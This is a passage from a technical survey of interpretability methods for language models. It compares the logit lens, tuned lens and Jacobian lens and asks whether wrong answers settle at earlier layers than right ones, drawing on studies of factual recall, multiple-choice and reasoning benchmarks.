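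Hu and colleagues define effective depth as the layer where the model shifts from building features to refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways. The first is the layer where updates start to reinforce what is already in the residual stream instead of cancelling it. The second is the layer where the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the output falls below half its maximum, and the third is the layer where the top five tokens first overlap with the output's by more than 30%. For the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on the completion task, these measures placed the shift at 69%, 95% and 97% of the model's depth. In one small model, the divergence measure placed it at layer 20 on the completion task, layer 1 on grade-school maths and layer 24 on the AIME. They acknowledge that the lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

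A hard problem need not consist of hard tokens, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found large differences between easy and hard tokens. The solution to a competition problem is full of function words, copied numbers and routine algebra, so a few tokens that need more depth would barely affect a measure taken over the whole text. A question's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to where any one token of its answer should settle.

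### Answers whose probability rises late

In written reasoning, the probability of the answer often stays low until near the end of the network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step in a written solution. This probability was near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and often jumped close to the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the increase came in the last 13% of the layers, or about four layers, in 12 of 14 configurations. The model's hard decision layer is layer 18.

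The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the order of four options and the other a probability over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the odds in favor of the answer token double at every layer and reach 8 to 1 at layer 32. Its probability is then 89% at the output, 33% at layer 28 and 3% at layer 24. Every layer changes the odds by the same factor, but a plot of the probability would rise sharply at the end. The answer could have been the highest-ranked of the four options throughout those layers.

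Li and colleagues also divide the answer's probability at the last layer by its probability at the first. In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this ratio reached 65,600 on a set of maths problems. Since no probability exceeds 1, the answer's probability under the lens must have been below 0.00002 at the first layer. A ratio this large mostly reflects that small starting value.

Early and late can also refer to a position in the written reasoning. Li and colleagues found that the correct answer often had a high probability at the last layer many steps before it appeared in the text. They count a solution as "premature convergence" if this happens at least two steps before. The category is based on the lag between the lens reading and the text, so a solution can qualify even if no necessary computation was missing. The method also can't detect early commitment to a wrong answer, because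 it tracks only the correct one. A model that strongly predicts a wrong answer therefore looks like one that hasn't settled on any answer.

To check that these readings reflected something the model used, Li and colleagues altered the residual stream along the answer token's direction. With $d$ as that token's row of the unembedding, scaled to length 1, they replaced the vector $h$ at the final position with

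$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $d$. Larger values reverse it, and $\alpha = 10$ leaves a component nine times the original size in the opposite direction. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most, so the results are close to the maximum effect. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched between right and wrong. MATH-500 contains maths problems, and ProsQA contains planning questions about invented categories. "R1" marks a version of the same Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

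| Benchmark | Model | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | R1 7B | 12% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 32B | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| MATH-500 | R1 32B | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| ProsQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| ProsQA | R1 7B | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| ProsQA | Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
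| ProsQA | R1 32B | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |

On a third benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, no figure exceeded 10%. The largest effect, 55%, comes from 11 of 20 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%, so it is only tentative evidence for a late decision. On MATH-500, the same model was most sensitive at the halfway point. Li and colleagues therefore do not claim that answers generally form late.

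Some of the switches may also be side effects of the strong push. At high strengths, some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer token, which would turn a right answer into a wrong one regardless of what the model had computed. An equally strong push in a random direction would show how often that happens. The figures do support the narrower claim that the component the lens reads in the intermediate layers can affect the answer.

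### Early settling as a sign of an easy example

Research on image classifiers gave early settling a favorable interpretation. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) proposed measuring how much computation an input needs by the depth at which its prediction settles, which they called prediction depth. To read a prediction from an intermediate layer, they found the training images with the most similar features at that layer and took the most common class among them. Prediction depth had simple relationships with the classifier's accuracy and confidence, and with how quickly it learned an example. If depth measures difficulty, the classifier should usually be right about examples that settle early.

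Belrose and colleagues compared the lasting-match depth of a language model's answers with another measure of difficulty, the point in training after which the model's answer to a question no longer changes. Using 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B and the tuned lens, they found positive rank correlations, from 0.16 to 0.66, on all 11 tasks in their results. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks, reaching −0.34 on one, so even the direction of the relationship can depend on the lens.

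Neither measure uses the correct answer. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia scored 21%, which is worse than guessing, yet the rank correlation between the two measures was still 0.50. Answers that settled in early layers tended to be those the model had reached early in training and kept. The correlation would be no lower if every early answer were wrong, so it can't show that answers that settle early are more likely to be correct.

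Early-exit decoding relies on the favorable interpretation. A program that uses it skips the remaining layers for a token once an intermediate prediction looks settled. Belrose and colleagues give CALM and DeeBERT as examples. In practice, an early exit only has to reproduce the full model's output. If the full model would have answered "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital, an early exit that gives the same wrong answer counts as a success. The success of early exit would therefore show that later layers often leave a prediction unchanged, but not that the prediction is right.

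Recent work still treats early exit mainly as a research opportunity. Hu and colleagues list it among the possible uses of their results. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Llama could drop the 14 layers after its hard decision layer on multiple-choice questions. But in their figures, its accuracy from that layer on is 14 to 17 points below the final accuracy on three of the four datasets. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU but a larger effect on maths, where one would expect an extra step of computation to matter.

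### Four combinations of depth and correctness

The favorable interpretation and the suspicion about early answers can both be true, because they describe different examples.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Settles early | "City" after "New York" | "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" |
| Settles late | "plasma" when completing a repeated phrase | One of four chemistry options that stay level until the last layers |

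The "plasma" case is nostalgebraist's example from GPT-2, where a word that seemed easy to predict became the top prediction only in the last layers. The two wrong answers are invented for illustration.

Only some early wrong answers are premature. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model could answer "Sydney" because the name often appears near "Australia" and becomes the top prediction before the layers that recall capitals have any effect. The answer is premature if those layers would otherwise have produced "Canberra". But if the model never learned that Canberra is the capital, it skipped no step, and more layers would not have helped. An early answer can also be premature and still right, as when a model biased toward choosing A does so on a question where A is correct.

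When a test mixes these cases, the overall correlation between settling early and being right can be positive or negative. Suppose a model settles early on 90% of easy questions and is right on 90% of them, regardless of when it settles. On hard questions, it settles early 40% of the time, and is right 20% of the time when it settles early and 60% when it settles late. The two tests below differ only in their mix of easy and hard questions.

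| Test | Accuracy of early answers | Accuracy of late answers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 easy and 100 hard questions | 87% | 78% |
| 100 easy and 900 hard questions | 34% | 61% |

Early settling looks like a good sign in the first test, although it lowers the score by 40 points on every group of hard questions. In the second test, it looks like a bad sign. Early answers can also be wrong more often without any of them being premature, if the questions that tend to produce early answers are also the ones for which the model has the least relevant information.

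### Separating an easy answer from a skipped step

One remedy is to compare questions of the same difficulty, such as pairs that need the same number of steps and have answers of the same type and length. Another is to group questions by how many other models get them right. If early answers are still more often wrong among questions matched in either way, easiness is a less likely explanation. Repeating a question is not enough when the answer is a single token, because the vectors at that position are the same on every run. Any depth based on the output distribution is therefore also the same, whether the sampled token is right or wrong.

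Matching questions on the model's own final confidence is riskier. Skipping a step may make the model less confident. Questions with equal confidence would then differ less in how many steps the model had skipped, and the comparison could hide part of the effect it was meant to measure. It would still be useful for testing whether settling depth adds anything to an already available confidence score.

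Matching can't remove every difference between questions, so a stronger test is to intervene in the computation and supply the step that is supposedly missing. Suppose the model is asked "What is the capital of the country where wild kangaroos live?" and settles early on "Sydney". Researchers could copy in a vector from another run that represents "Australia" but contains no information about its capital. If the answer changes to "Canberra", the model could use the missing step once it was supplied. The same intervention should change little on questions the model already answers correctly. Skipping the layers after an answer settles would not separate easy answers from premature ones, because both would probably stay the same.

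Another test would be to weaken the early top prediction. If "Sydney" is premature, suppressing it in the early layers should allow later layers to promote "Canberra". If the correct capital isn't stored in the model, another wrong city should replace "Sydney". Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and in one ProsQA example their intervention corrected a wrong answer. But their percentages combine changes in both directions, and they don't sort the questions by settling depth.

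A simpler intervention is to let the model write out its steps. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 27% for direct answers and 69% with written reasoning. On ProsQA, direct answers were almost never right, while accuracy with reasoning was above 94%. The direct answers lacked some computation that the models could carry out in writing. This doesn't establish that they settled too early, because the task may need more successive steps than one pass through the layers can provide, however late the answer settles.

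## How a lens reading can mislead

A settling depth is only meaningful if the lens shows the model's current prediction at each layer, and in some models the logit lens clearly doesn't. On a test passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. A settling depth based on those logit-lens readings would be late for nearly every token, regardless of what the earlier layers had computed. Other failures are harder to notice because the readings look sensible.

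### Vectors the unembedding misreads

The logit lens relies on every layer using the same coordinates as the last one, but the directions that carry information change with depth. Belrose and colleagues measured this change with covariance matrices, which record the directions in which a layer's vectors vary most. The matrices were less similar when the layers were further apart, and they often changed sharply at the last layer.

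A few entries of the vector can also be far larger than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from that layer on. The final normalisation makes them more disruptive because it divides the whole vector by its overall size. If a vector has 100 entries of size 1 and one of them grows to 100, normalisation shrinks the other 99 to about a tenth of their former value, and any differences between logits that depend on those 99 entries shrink too.

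Belrose and colleagues measured the lenses' predictions by perplexity, which is low when a prediction gives the actual next token a high probability. (A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens.) The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM. nostalgebraist had tried to fix the logit lens on GPT-Neo by running the model's last layer before the unembedding, which helped only partly. In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens did with or without that extra layer.

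### Tokens the lens favors in every text

The logit lens can also be biased toward the same tokens at a given layer, whatever the text. Suppose the updates from the later layers add up to a vector $b$ on average. The logit lens leaves $b$ out, so if we ignore normalisation, it makes the score of each token $v$ too low by $w_v \cdot b$ at every position, where $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding. If that product is 3 for the comma, the comma's score is too low by 3, which lowers its odds against a token whose product is 0 by a factor of about 20.

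To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the intermediate predictions over many positions and compared the result with the average output:

$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = D_{KL}(\bar p_L \,\|\, \bar q_\ell).$$

Averaging over many texts tends to cancel errors that vary in direction from text to text, but it leaves any consistent bias toward certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means the tokens the model usually predicts received, as a geometric average, between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the probability they should have had. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits.

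Belrose and colleagues argue that logit lens readings can't be interpreted as a belief that changes in response to evidence, because one can predict the direction of the change without seeing the text. Whatever the text, tokens that the lens overrates will tend to settle in earlier layers than tokens it underrates. If a model is biased toward "yes" on a set of yes-or-no questions, most of its wrong answers will be "yes". A lens that overrates "yes" would then make wrong answers appear to settle earlier, even if the model computed "yes" and "no" in the same way.

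### The input token at layer 0

Before any layer has run, the residual stream contains little more than the embedding of the current token. Many models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so applying the lens at layer 0 compares the token's vector with itself and with every other token's vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, the input token gets the highest score. A prompt that ends in "yes" would therefore produce a high score for "yes" at layer 0. If the model also answers "yes", the first-match depth could be 0.

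The effect can last well beyond layer 0, as in the BLOOM and OPT 125M readings described earlier. Both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but so does GPT-2, where the logit lens works reasonably well. So how long the effect lasts must also depend on how soon the layers overwrite the embedding. An artefact of this kind also appeared in a study of sign errors, discussed in the next section.

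The layer-0 reading is also a useful control. If it already separates right answers from wrong ones, the difference comes from the last token of the prompt, because the model has not yet computed anything.

### The right idea in the wrong word

The model may represent the right answer while the token for it still ranks low. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models four words with their Chinese translations and asked for the translation of a fifth, such as the French "fleur" (flower). They chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could follow both versions through the layers with the logit lens. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 80 layers.

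| Layers | Entropy | Leading version | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

The two smaller models went through the same sequence, and so did all three models when they had to fill in a missing Chinese word. When the task was only to repeat a word, the English version still rose first in German, French and Russian, but in Chinese the two versions rose together. Repeating a word is very easy, so a late match here is not a sign of difficulty.

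The settling measures give different results for the translation task. By the top-token rule, the answer settles after layer 70. With an entropy threshold of 2 bits, it settles soon after layer 40, on an English word that the model does not output. A count of changes would include the switch from "flower" to its Chinese equivalent, even though the meaning is the same.

Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama 2 first answers in English and then translates. They propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations happen to lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. Their evidence is the token energy in the last column of the table, which measures how closely a vector $h$ lines up with the rows of the unembedding:

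$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of }\cos^2(h, w_v)\text{ over all tokens }v}{\text{mean of }\cos^2(w_u, w_v)\text{ over all pairs of tokens}}.$$

A token energy of 100% would mean that $h$ is as close to the rows of the unembedding matrix as they typically are to each other. At 20%, most of the vector lies in directions that have little effect on the logits. The model can use those directions to store information about the context or the target language, but the lens does not show it. Low token energy does not by itself make a reading wrong, since it is only 30% even in the last layers, where the reading approaches the model's actual output.

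A token unrelated to the next word can also rank high. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the paper's new lens (described below) showed "nine" and then "seven", before switching to "edly" in the last layers. The logit lens also picked up "nine" and "seven" in this task. The ending of "crookedly" is easy to predict, especially when copying, but a settling measure would count the prediction as settling late and the two numbers as candidates that the model had rejected.

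### More confidence in the same answer

The last layers can make a prediction look more confident without changing how the tokens are ranked. Suppose a late layer removes a component of the residual stream that has little effect on the logits after unembedding. Normalisation then scales up what is left, and all the logits grow by roughly the same factor.

In the earlier three-token example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, tripling the logits would raise the top token's probability from 67% to 95%. The entropy would fall from 0.83 to 0.21 nats, below the 0.25-nat threshold that Meng and colleagues use for entropy collapse, so the entropy rule would detect a late collapse. But the tokens would stay in the same order, so the top-token rule would detect no change, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions would be only 0.11 bits.

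How much of this happens in real models is uncertain. In Wendler and colleagues' experiment, the rise in token energy from 20% to 30% would make a typical logit about one and a half times as large, but the leading token changes in the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer when building their lens sometimes made the readings noisier. They suggest, but did not test, that this layer may specialise in calibrating the prediction. Researchers could reduce the problem by fitting one scaling factor for each layer on separate text before measuring entropy. This would remove changes in confidence that are common to the whole layer, but not those that vary between prompts.

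### What the tuned lens corrects and what it adds

The tuned lens addresses several of these faults. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was much less biased than the logit lens. It also gives usable readings for BLOOM, where the logit lens works poorly.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may show an answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a prompt where the model has to identify Mars in order to answer "red". Their own lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments of words until 58% of the model's depth, and "Mars" and "red" after that. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards. Gurnee and colleagues explain that an early vector can show what kind of token the answer will be, and the tuned lens then gives the most likely token of that kind. A matrix and a constant are enough for this. If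 "red" is the most common output when a vector encodes a request for a color, training will raise the score of "red" for every such vector.

One prompt can't prove this explanation, because the model might already have computed the answer by 38% of its depth. A better test would use similar questions with less common answers. If the lens showed "red" before the model answered "blue", the early reading would probably reflect the lens's training.

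A tuned lens could make wrong answers appear to settle earlier than correct ones, which would be a serious problem for any study of wrong answers. Suppose the lens gives "Sydney" as soon as a vector indicates that the answer is an Australian city. Its reading will then match the output early for a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital and late for one that correctly names Canberra, even if both models did the same computation up to that point.

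A lens can also make an answer seem to settle too early. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would be trained to turn the English-like vectors of the middle layers into the final Chinese token. The English stage would then disappear from the readings, and the Chinese answer would seem to settle much earlier.

In the earliest layers, the tuned lens may add little beyond general word frequencies. If a lens could extract nothing useful from the vectors, training would lead it to predict the average output distribution at every position, since that minimises the loss. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the difference between the tuned lens's readings and the logit lens's came from the constant $b_\ell$. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at these depths, although strictly the input still enters through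 the vector, and only the improvement over the logit lens does not depend on it. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues, who studied other models, found such common tokens in early tuned-lens readings. A "the" in an early reading could be the lens's default output rather than the model's guess.

A tuned lens may also fail on vectors unlike those in its training data. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. It matched Vicuna's output on chat text about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, but on general text its divergence from the output was up to 0.3 bits per byte higher. A token of English text is about four bytes long, so the difference could exceed 1 bit per token, which is enough to affect measures that use a divergence threshold.

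The result was worse in *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, a small experiment posted on a forum, which used a version of Llama 3.2 1B that does some of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of text. A tuned lens trained on those vectors did not work on the model's ordinary ones. Tuned lenses are usually trained on general text, so researchers should recheck them before using them on exam questions or long written reasoning.

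### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a vector affects later output. They make a very small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculate how the last layer's vectors change at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a single matrix for each layer:

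$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method reduces to the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses such methods to look for hidden behavior in fine-tuned models, notes that the two methods agree at the last layer, where $J_\ell$ is the identity.

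To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to use an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens was best at revealing this concept on all six sets, and the tuned lens was worst overall. On two of the sets, the tuned lens revealed almost nothing. The next token in those sets was only a period or a line break, so training a lens to predict it did little to make the lens show the concept.

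The tuned lens matched the model's own next-token predictions best at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they designed the J-lens to reveal intermediate concepts. But it makes the J-lens a poor way to measure settling depth, because a concept it reveals may influence a later sentence rather than predict the next token. The J-lens also gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the layers, and it cannot represent a concept that takes more than one token.

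### Decodable, used, or ready to output

An early reading of the correct answer can support three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Suitable check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is decodable at this layer. | A second lens or a lens trained on other text gives the same reading, and a random or shuffled control does not. | The model may never use the information. |
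| The model uses the answer at this layer. | Removing or replacing the information changes the output as expected. | The intervention may have side effects, or the model may have a second copy. |
| The model would output the answer if it stopped here. | Researchers remove the later layers and run the model. | Models are rarely trained to stop early. |

A logit lens reading is, by definition, the output of the model with its later layers removed. But ordinary training never requires a model to answer from an intermediate layer, so a nonsensical reading does not mean that the vector at that layer lacks the answer. A tuned lens reading is the output of the shortened model plus a map that was not part of the original model.

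A second lens can show whether a reading depends on one method, but only where the two lenses could give different readings. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no agreement between their three lenses in the first third of the layers and near-complete agreement in the last few, where all three approach the model's output. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, therefore leaves the last layer out of its analysis. Even in the middle layers, agreement is not fully independent evidence, because all three lenses use the same unembedding.

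Training a lens on different text tests whether its readings depend on the training data. *Silent Dissent* also tested whether they depend on the version of the model used to fit the lens. The available J-lens for Google's Gemma had been fitted on the base model, so the researchers fitted another on the instruction-tuned model and kept the original for comparison. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compares the J-lens with another recent method, the R-lens. It uses versions fitted on identical data, so the choice of text can't explain any difference between them.

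A control measures how often a method would find a pattern by chance. Barez and colleagues recommend controls for probes, which are classifiers trained to extract a property from internal vectors. Researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the real probe is 85% accurate and the control is 80% accurate, most of the apparent success may come from the probe's capacity to fit data.

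A simple control for settling depth would be to compare each question's intermediate predictions with the model's output for a different question of the same kind. Suppose the top token at layer 5 matches the model's own output for 35% of questions and the shuffled output for 30%. Most of the matches at layer 5 would then provide little evidence about the individual question. Researchers should calculate both rates separately for right and wrong answers, because common answers will produce more accidental matches.

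Belrose and colleagues show why such controls matter. They used both the logit lens and the tuned lens to translate model parameters into lists of tokens, and scored how coherent the lists were. For one set of attention parameters, the score was 0.075 with the logit lens and 0.124 with the tuned lens. For random matrices, which contain nothing learned, the scores were 0.070 and 0.116, an improvement about 94% as large.

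Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information a lens decodes. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. They replaced the component along each direction with its average value and measured how much the model's own output changed. The rank correlation between the effect on the lens and the effect on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model, so at this layer the lens relied on information that the model also used.

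Other directions may matter more for intermediate concepts. On questions that require several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal representation of each concept into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A lens can therefore capture little of a vector's variance but still capture the part that most affects the model's answer.

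It is harder to interpret the result when removing information doesn't change the output because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have another copy or be able to reach the answer by a different route. An intervention can also produce a vector that the model never encounters in normal use, and any change in the output may then be a side effect of that unusual vector.

Activation transplantation reduces this risk by using a vector from a real run, although the vector may still be unusual in its new context. Its results do not always match the lens. Gupta and colleagues found rough agreement in three of four models, but a later section describes a gap in Llama. *PatchLens* gives an example with a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. At layer 20, the logit lens at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When the researchers copied the vector from that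 position into the same layer of a run about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector contained enough information to produce "Paris", even though the lens ranked it third.

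## Short answers: whether wrong ones settle earlier

Answers of one or a few tokens are the simplest test of whether wrong answers settle earlier, because the first token usually decides whether the answer is right, and that token settles at a single depth. At least four studies have compared right and wrong answers of this length. In one, on facts that a model knows but sometimes gets wrong, the wrong answers appeared in earlier layers than the right ones, but only with one of two lenses. In the other three, wrong answers mostly settled at about the same depth as right ones or slightly later.

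### A guess in place of a recalled fact

A model can answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to compare right and wrong answers about the same fact. They wrote up to four prompts for each kind of fact in CounterFact, a dataset about people, places and products, for a total of more than 30,000 prompts. Their main model, Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 layers. It correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". After "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the information provided.

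With the tuned lens, correct outputs mostly emerged around layer 20, while wrong outputs were visible earlier, in the Barrow example from the first layer. Jiang and colleagues infer that producing a correct answer includes a recall step at around layer 20, which the model skips when it gets the answer wrong, carrying an early guess through to the output instead. If so, these errors are cases of premature convergence.

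The logit lens gave the opposite order, with wrong outputs becoming visible only in the last two layers, later than right ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the guess is present early, but in a form that the unembedding cannot decode until the end. Alternatively, the tuned lens might supply the guess itself, as it may have done with "red" for the color of Mars. The readings from the two lenses alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

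An experiment that does not rely on a lens gives some support to the first explanation. Using more than 200 pairs, Jiang and colleagues set the output of one attention block or MLP to zero at one position and measured the effect on the answer. In the first half of the network, removing outputs at the subject's name affected the answer much less in failed recalls than in successful ones, as expected if the model had drawn little information from the name before it answered. But a reply like "not clear" needs little information about Isaac Barrow anyway.

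### What the 30% and 78% count

Jiang and colleagues say in their summary that the correct answer reaches the top rank about 30% of the time when the output is wrong, compared with 78% when it is right. For each kind of fact, they apparently looked at the layers before the output, found the one where the correct answer's token most often ranked first under the logit lens, and took the share of runs in which it did so at that layer. They then averaged these shares over all kinds of fact. The figures don't give the share of runs in which the correct answer ranked first at one or more layers.

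| Token followed | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The output, when it is right | 78% | 93% |
| The output, when it is wrong | 68% | 93% |
| The correct answer, when the output is wrong | 31% | 57% |

Much of the gap between 78% and 31% follows from how the rows are defined. The token in the first row is the model's output, so it must rank first at the last layer, and the readings approach that result as depth increases, whereas the third row tracks a token that is by definition not the output. The gap still suggests that the model often failed to retrieve the fact, although in some failed runs the correct answer ranked first at an earlier layer and then dropped.

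The first two rows give the relevant comparison for settling depth. Even at the layer where they led most often, wrong outputs led less often than right ones. On average, at least 32% of wrong outputs and at least 22% of right ones were not leading just before the end, so these runs settled only at the output. The comparison shows no sign that wrong answers settle early.

### Hedges and wrong names

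The right and wrong outputs also differed in the kinds of words they contained. Jiang and colleagues counted an output as wrong if its first ten tokens did not include the answer, so hedges and irrelevant remarks counted as errors. They sorted a random sample of errors by hand, and their table lists 204: 109 wrong names or other wrong entities, 38 expressions of uncertainty and 57 irrelevant continuations.

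Some of the apparent difference between right and wrong answers may come from the kinds of words they begin with. A correct answer in this dataset begins with a name or a noun, while a wrong answer that hedges can begin with a function word such as "not", and function words become the tuned lens's top prediction many layers before content words do. Comparing correct answers with only the wrong answers that are names would test this, but Jiang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

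Averaging could exaggerate the effect. Suppose the tuned lens gives 40% of wrong outputs a high probability from the first layer, while the probability of the other 60% stays low until layer 25. The average curve would then show a moderate probability in the early layers, although most of the wrong outputs had a low one there.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise wrong outputs from these curves, using the output token's probability at every layer. With the curves from both lenses, it was correct for 88% of outputs from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, 87% for OPT 6.7B and 82% for Pythia 6.9B. The curves clearly contain information about correctness, but it need not come from the early layers. The input seems to include the probability at the last layer, which was often low for wrong outputs, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how well that probability would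 do by itself. They also don't report the share of outputs that were wrong, so we can't tell how accurate a constant guess would be. They divided the curves into training and test sets at random, so one wording of a fact could be in the training set and another in the test set.

In Pythia, the tuned-lens curves gave 76% accuracy and the logit-lens curves gave 82%. The early guesses that the tuned lens shows were therefore not the most useful part of the signal in that model.

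### Letters instead of words

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difference between hedges and names, because every answer is a letter. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* compares right and wrong answers to such questions in five models: Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mistral Nemo Instruct. The 17 test sets came from 11 datasets, one split into three parts and some used both with and without a supporting passage. The study used the tuned lens but considered only the probabilities of the answer letters, rescaled to sum to one. It took the readings at the opening bracket that ended each prompt, so any artefact of that token at layer 0 would be the same for right and wrong answers.

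In each model, the average probability of the chosen letter followed largely the same curve for right and wrong answers. It rose abruptly at the same layers but reached a lower level for wrong answers. The distributions of lasting-match depth also peaked at similar layers.

The differences that did appear mostly contradict the hypothesis, because wrong answers settled later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test set, with a median of about 0.25. (The paper's text gives 97% of the correlations as positive and 80% as below 0.3, but its table gives 95% and 68%.) If half the answers were wrong and the settling depths in each group were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that a randomly chosen wrong answer settled later than a randomly chosen right one about 64% of the time. The four negative correlations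 went no lower than −0.17, and three of them came from the two Mistral models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

How closely the groups coincide depends on the test. On SciQ, a science question set, the correlation was 0.48 in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct, too large to dismiss. In these two models, right and wrong answers differed more in depth on datasets where the model was more accurate, after an adjustment for chance. The instruction-tuned Llama showed a similar trend that just missed statistical significance, and the two larger models showed no such trend. The paper suggests that more competent models may learn to use their layers differently when they are uncertain.

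Lucky guesses are a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 10% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It will get about 33% right, and 69% of its right answers will be guesses. If it has learned 80%, it will get 85% right, and only 6% of those will be guesses. In the first case, most of the right answers are guesses, just like the wrong ones, so both should settle at similar depths even if the model settles early on every answer it has learned.

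The study also measures only when the model settles on a letter. The experiments with different labels suggested that this measure could miss an early preference for the content of a wrong option.

### Confident answers about rare and common facts

Huang and colleagues compared only answers that were names and that the model gave with high confidence. Their questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and TriviaQA, which covers more common knowledge. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%, so one improbable token could exclude it. They applied the logit lens to the first token of each answer and measured the lasting match.

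| Model | Layers | Average depth, right answers | Average depth, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 32 | 27.2 (85%) | 27.9 (87%) |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 27.3 (85%) | 28.4 (89%) |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 36 | 31.6 (88%) | 32.1 (89%) |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 35.4 (98%) | 35.3 (98%) |

On average, wrong answers settled up to about one layer later than right ones in three of the models and at the same depth in the fourth. The averages for right answers each cover 500 cases. Those for wrong answers also cover 500 in each instruction-tuned model, but only 97 in the base Mistral and 50 in the base Qwen, where confident errors were rare.

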